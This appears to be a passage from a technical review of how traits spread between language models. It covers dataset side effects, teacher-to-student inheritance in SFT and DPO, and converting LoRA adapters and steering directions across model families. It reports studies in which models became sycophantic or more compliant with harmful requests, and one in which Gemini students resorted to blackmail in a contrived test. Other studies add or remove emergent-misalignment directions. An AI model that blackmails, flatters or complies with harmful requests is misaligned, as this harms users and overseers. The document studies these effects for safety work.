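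Many of the datasets had the same side effect in other model families and sizes, even though the search used only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. This is stronger evidence than the scores on Qwen3-1.7B, because a search through thousands of candidates will pick some that scored well by luck. Ye and colleagues guarded against the first judge's biases by having a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score the candidates again. But both judges scored the same stored answers, so this doesn't guard against a lucky sample of answers. A model from another family has to produce new answers, so luck is much less likely to explain a repeated effect.

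Reading the data gives limited protection against side effects. On 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers identified the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier LLM scored 86% on the same datasets. Before training, a developer could therefore ask a strong model what side effects a dataset might have, and use the answer to decide what to test afterwards.

### Deleting examples or changing the teacher

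When a student model has inherited an unwanted trait, deleting the responsible examples and retraining can work if the trait is visible in particular examples. DPO on the OLMo 3 preference data made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, describes how the company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one didn't. Targeted changes to the data could then reduce the problem.

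Blank, Ying and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy, ranking the pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the change that DPO had made in the model's activations. In earlier research, removing the top 30,000 pairs by this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing even 60,000 made no difference to sycophancy. This fits the finding that 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to reproduce almost all of the original rise in sycophancy. If nearly every pair contributes a little, a filter would have to discard most of the dataset.

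Google DeepMind met the same problem with SFT on its Gemini models. Its researchers had traced most safety-relevant properties of these models to pretraining and SFT, not to reinforcement learning. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) examined three unwanted traits: Gemini doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

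The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not with OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar pattern, in that students tended to show more of a trait when their teachers showed more of it. Students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more inclined to blackmail.

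Next the researchers looked for the prompts that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000, an answer mentioned a date, and in 540 an answer involved role-play. They compared two ways of treating these prompts when Gemini had written all the other answers:

| Treatment | Date confusion (734 date prompts) | Blackmail (540 role-play prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the prompts | Almost no change | Almost no change |
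| Replace Gemini's answers with OLMo's | Trait disappears | Trait disappears |

Replacing Gemini's answers at random reduced date confusion roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Replacing 7% of the answers should therefore have removed about 7% of the confusion, but replacing the 7% that answered date prompts removed all of it.

This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to handle dates, so it behaves consistently with the remaining 9,266 answers, which all come from Gemini. A replacement answer gives it an example of what to do instead. The post is an informal report of preliminary results and doesn't establish whether the student infers a whole character from the other answers or generalises from milder cases that the filter missed.

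They think subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Tang and colleagues have since shown that it can still occur between models with different starting weights, but the transfer they found was weak. The Gemini students also learned from ordinary text, where weak clues are a simpler explanation.

Changing the teacher doesn't remove every trait. Gemini's negative emotion fell when the team switched from its usual prompts to OLMo's, and which model wrote the answers then made little difference. Blackmail was easier to introduce than to trace to its source. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts about harmful requests increased it, even when OLMo's answers made up nearly all the data. A developer who finds an inherited trait could start by having a different model answer the prompts most closely related to it, then repeat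 the test that revealed the problem, since the trait may have other sources.

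## Moving a finished adapter or direction to another model

A developer who has a cautious adapter for Llama and switches to Qwen can easily train again on the same thousand answers, but someone who downloaded the adapter may never have had them. Several methods convert a finished adapter for use on another model. Tests of these methods measure almost only task accuracy. Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from moving a single direction in a model's activations, which is a simpler problem.

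### Why the file doesn't fit

Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers per layer, while Qwen2.5-1.5B uses 1,536, so an adapter for one has the wrong number of rows and columns for the other. Models also differ in depth. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so ten layers of an adapter for the Qwen model have no counterpart in the Gemma model.

Converting an adapter for another model requires translating its internal coordinates, even when the models are the same size. For example, reordering a model's internal coordinates the same way in every matrix produces a model that gives exactly the same answers. If $\Pi$ is the permutation matrix for this reordering, a matrix $W$ whose inputs and outputs both use these coordinates becomes $\Pi W\Pi^\top$, so the adapter's correction $\Delta W$ has to become $\Pi\,\Delta W\,\Pi^\top$. Separately pretrained models differ by more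 than a reordering, so an exact conversion may not exist.

An adapter can perform worse even on an updated version of the same model. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached old adapters to updated versions of their base model, and every combination performed worse than the original pairing. The size of the drop depended on the kind of update.

### Cross-LoRA step by step

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, convert an adapter using only the two models' weights, with no text and no further training. The conversion took about six minutes on one data-centre GPU. For each matrix, it has three steps:

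1. Decompose the source matrix $W_s$ and the target matrix $W_t$ into singular vectors, and keep the 320 directions that each matrix stretches most. Call the output directions $U_s$ and $U_t$, and the input directions $V_s$ and $V_t$.
2. Find the linear map $P_U$ that brings $U_s$ as close as possible to $U_t$, and a second map $P_V$ that does the same for the input directions. The aligned directions are $\tilde U = P_U U_s$ and $\tilde V = P_V V_s$.
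3. Project the adapter's update onto the aligned directions:

$$\Delta W_t = \tilde U\big(\tilde U^\top \Delta W_s\,\tilde V\big)\tilde V^\top$$

A two-dimensional example, keeping one direction instead of 320, shows what this does. Let

$$W_s=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_t=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_s=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices respond most strongly to the first input. The source then pushes its output towards $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the target towards $(1, 0)$. The adapter simply strengthens the source's push. Step 2 maps $(0.6, 0.8)$ onto $(1, 0)$, and step 3 gives

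$$\Delta W_t=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The target receives 60% of the update, even though the update followed the source's main direction exactly.

The loss occurs because step 2 can always match the two sets of directions perfectly. $\tilde U$ is then identical to $U_t$, and the formula no longer depends on the source's directions. An update towards $(0.8, -0.6)$, which the source matrix doesn't use, would keep 80% of its strength. The alternative formula $U_t(U_s^\top\Delta W_s V_s)V_t^\top$ would carry over the first update in full and discard the second. But it assumes that the strongest directions in the two models have the same function, which isn't guaranteed.

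The printed formula also works only for matrices of equal size. The four models in the experiments all have different widths, so the software must include a step that the formula omits.

Another weakness of the algorithm is that it pairs matrices by name, so it matches layer 20 to layer 20, even though that layer is a little over halfway through Qwen2.5-3B and more than three-quarters of the way through Gemma 2 2B. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, used data to learn which layers correspond in 42 pairings of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and allowing only one source layer made the match worse on every retrieval measure.

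Xia and colleagues argue that 320 directions are enough because they hold over 99% of a weight matrix's squared size. But that figure is for the original matrix, and the low overlaps Mou and colleagues report suggest that an adapter's update may lie mostly outside those directions. If an update to a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix were unrelated to the target's leading directions, the projection would keep about $(320/3072)^2 \approx 1\%$ of its squared size, or a tenth of its size.

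### How much of the gain survives

Xia and colleagues tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice questions, three on school science and one, HellaSwag, on everyday situations. They compared converted adapters with adapters trained directly on the target model. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unadapted model, in percentage points.

| Target model | Adapter | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
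|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trained | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Converted | +2.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Trained | +2.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Converted | +3.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Converted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
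| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Converted | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Training raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average and conversion raised it by 0.5, so conversion kept a little over half of a small gain. The paper's text gives a comparison more favourable to conversion, with average relative gains of 0.848% for converted adapters and 0.976% for trained ones, but the 16 results in its table average 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.32% for trained ones.

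About 80% of the converted adapters' gain comes from ARC-Challenge on Llama and Gemma. ARC-Challenge has around 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference is about 2 points. Gemma's gain is just under two standard errors, and Llama's is about one. In four of the 16 cases, accuracy was unchanged to the last reported digit, which could happen if the projection removed nearly all of the update.

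The study compares Cross-LoRA with simply resizing the adapter's matrices, for one transfer from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama. On ARC-Challenge, resizing slightly lowered Llama's score, while Cross-LoRA raised it. On ARC-Easy, resizing did almost as well as Cross-LoRA. A random update of the same size would have been another useful control, because any small disturbance can move a score by about a point.

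Xia and colleagues also conclude that conversion works best between similar architectures, but the largest average gain they quote, 2.63%, is for a transfer from Gemma to Llama, which they consider mismatched. The transfer from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama, which they consider compatible, lowered accuracy by 0.20%.

They tested no behavioural trait, so the results don't show whether a hedging or warm adapter would still work after conversion.

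### The same idea in image generators

Cross-LoRA builds on *LORA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generators. *LORA-X* restricts the adapter during training so that it can only change how strongly the source model stretches its own 320 leading directions. No part of the adapter lies outside those directions, so none can be lost from there in the transfer. The adapter still depends on the target model having similar directions, so the method attaches it only to layers where the two models are similar enough.

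The adapters transferred image styles from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL to related models. For the BlueFire style, a converted adapter scored 0.332 on an automatic measure of human preference, compared with 0.331 for one trained directly on the target model. In the paper's example images, an ordinary low-rank adapter moved without training did not reproduce the style. Cross-LoRA may have the same problem, since it converts ordinary adapters.

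Image style is more like tone of voice than answering science questions is. But the source and target models here were versions or close relatives of each other, so the result is only weak evidence about whether warmth can be moved from Llama to Qwen.

### Matching activations instead of weights

In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) define an update by its effect on a model's activations, then look for a change to the target model that has the same effect. They report consistent improvements over other methods in vision and language models of different widths.

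Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, run the same text through both models and fit a linear map $T$ that turns the target's activations $X_t$ into the source's activations $X_s$:

$$X_t T \approx X_s, \qquad A' = A\,T^\top, \qquad B' = B$$

The adapter's $A$ matrix then takes the target's activations as input, translated into the coordinates it was trained on. The $B$ matrix, which maps the result back, stays the same, so the method relies on the two models having similar output coordinates. This is reasonable here because the target, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a version of the source, Qwen2.5-7B, extended to handle images.

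Dinh and colleagues use the converted adapter only as a starting point for more training. Across ten text tasks, average accuracy after that training was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% from a random start. In the one task order where they also tested the adapter without the map, accuracy was 83.66% with the map and 83.00% without it. Most of the tasks involve classification, including recognising emotions in text, and none measures how the model itself expresses emotion. Dinh and colleagues say that moving an adapter between Qwen and a different family, such as Llama, would first require a way to match their tokens and modules.

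Gains from merging models across architectures are also small. In *Transport and Merge* (2026), merging raised average accuracy on finance questions from 32% to 34%, and an additional adaptation step raised it to 35%. On medical questions, the average was almost unchanged after merging alone (46.3% to 46.2%) and rose to 47.9% with the additional step.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) trains adapters on attention patterns, which are more alike across models than activations are. These patterns encode syntax, so this method may work better for grammatical tasks than for traits such as warmth.

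### Retraining on synthetic data

The main alternative to conversion is to generate new training data with the adapted source model. *TiTok* (2025) describes an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, in which the target model generates questions, the source model answers them with its adapter attached, and a classifier filters the results. The target model then learns a new adapter from the filtered data. *TiTok* adds a way to select which tokens to train on, and its experiments include a transfer from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B.

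This avoids the coordinate problem because only text passes between the models. But it amounts to training on another family's data, so Qwen would learn to hedge where Llama is uncertain and might pick up other Llama traits.

### Moving a direction for doubt or misalignment

A steering direction is easier to move than an adapter because it is a single vector and doesn't have to take the target's activations as input. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that reduces expressed doubt in Qwen3 1.7B and mapped it linearly into larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. This is the closest result to the developer's cautious trait, though it reduces doubt rather than increasing it. All the models belong to one family and share a tokeniser, and the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for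 each model.

Sudakov and colleagues also moved a steering intervention between models, and their learned map worked better than the alternatives they tried. But the most careful test between model families shows how easily such a success can mislead. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained adapters on insecure code for small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models. Syed measured how many of 115 answers to non-coding prompts contained code or references to insecure coding. This shift is off-target, but much milder than giving harmful advice.

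Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed between 21 and 51 of these answers. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length removed at most two, so the particular direction mattered. Syed then mapped directions between families. In 6 of the 12 pairings, the mapped direction removed between 13 and 46 answers, but random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, had comparable effects. These reductions are therefore not evidence of successful transfer, because the target model was evidently reacting to the size of the change and not to its direction.

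A better map might give a different result. Syed appears to have fitted each map on the same 115 prompts, which is too few to determine most of a map between activations with at least 1,536 coordinates. Syed also mentions that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) moved sycophancy directions between the Llama and Qwen families with a nonlinear method. Sycophancy is a real behavioural trait, but their experiments lacked these controls, so a general disturbance could explain that effect too.

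Removing a behaviour is also easier than adding one. When Syed added each model's own direction to the version not trained on insecure code, the count rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three models. The developer wants to add caution, so testing only whether a behaviour can be suppressed would not be enough.

### Evidence from close relatives

Transfer works better between models that share their pretraining. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues tested their Big Five adapters for instruction-tuned Llama on blends of the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights:

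$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{base}} + t\,W_{\text{instruct}}$$

The adapters still worked at $t = 0.25$, when three-quarters of the weighting came from the pretrained model. At lower values of $t$, the scores got worse, but the cause is unclear because a model with so little instruction tuning may not answer a questionnaire properly. Baines and colleagues leave open whether the adapters would also work on a Llama already trained to have a very different persona.

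Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction between related Qwen2.5-32B checkpoints. They calculated the direction as the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They added it to a late layer of another checkpoint that shared only pretraining with the source, such as the original pretrained model. With directions from three training runs, an average of 2.8% of the recipient's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% with random directions of the same length. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

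The effect also appeared on 20 questions that were not used to find the direction. With the direction, 6.3% of 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with none. The transferred direction therefore had an effect that a random one did not, though it changed only a few answers in every hundred.

The same direction failed in an even closer relative, the ordinary instruction-tuned model. When Drake and Eberstadt added it there, none of 800 answers were misaligned. A different misalignment direction, which they had built in that model, made 11.5% of answers misaligned at a strength where the transplanted one had no effect. They suggest, but did not test, that the transplanted direction contained parts specific to the fine-tuned model it came from.

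The successful transfers depend on shared pretraining. Pretraining largely fixes what each coordinate means before instruction tuning or an adapter changes the weights, so the same correction usually works on a related model without translation. Llama and Qwen acquired their coordinates independently, so an adapter's success on every relative of Llama doesn't show whether a map to Qwen's coordinates exists or whether anyone can find it.

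For the cautious adapter, a direct test would be to convert it from Llama to Qwen and check whether Qwen hedges more on questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right. This Qwen would be compared with an unadapted Qwen, a Qwen with a random update of the same size, and a Qwen trained directly on the same data.
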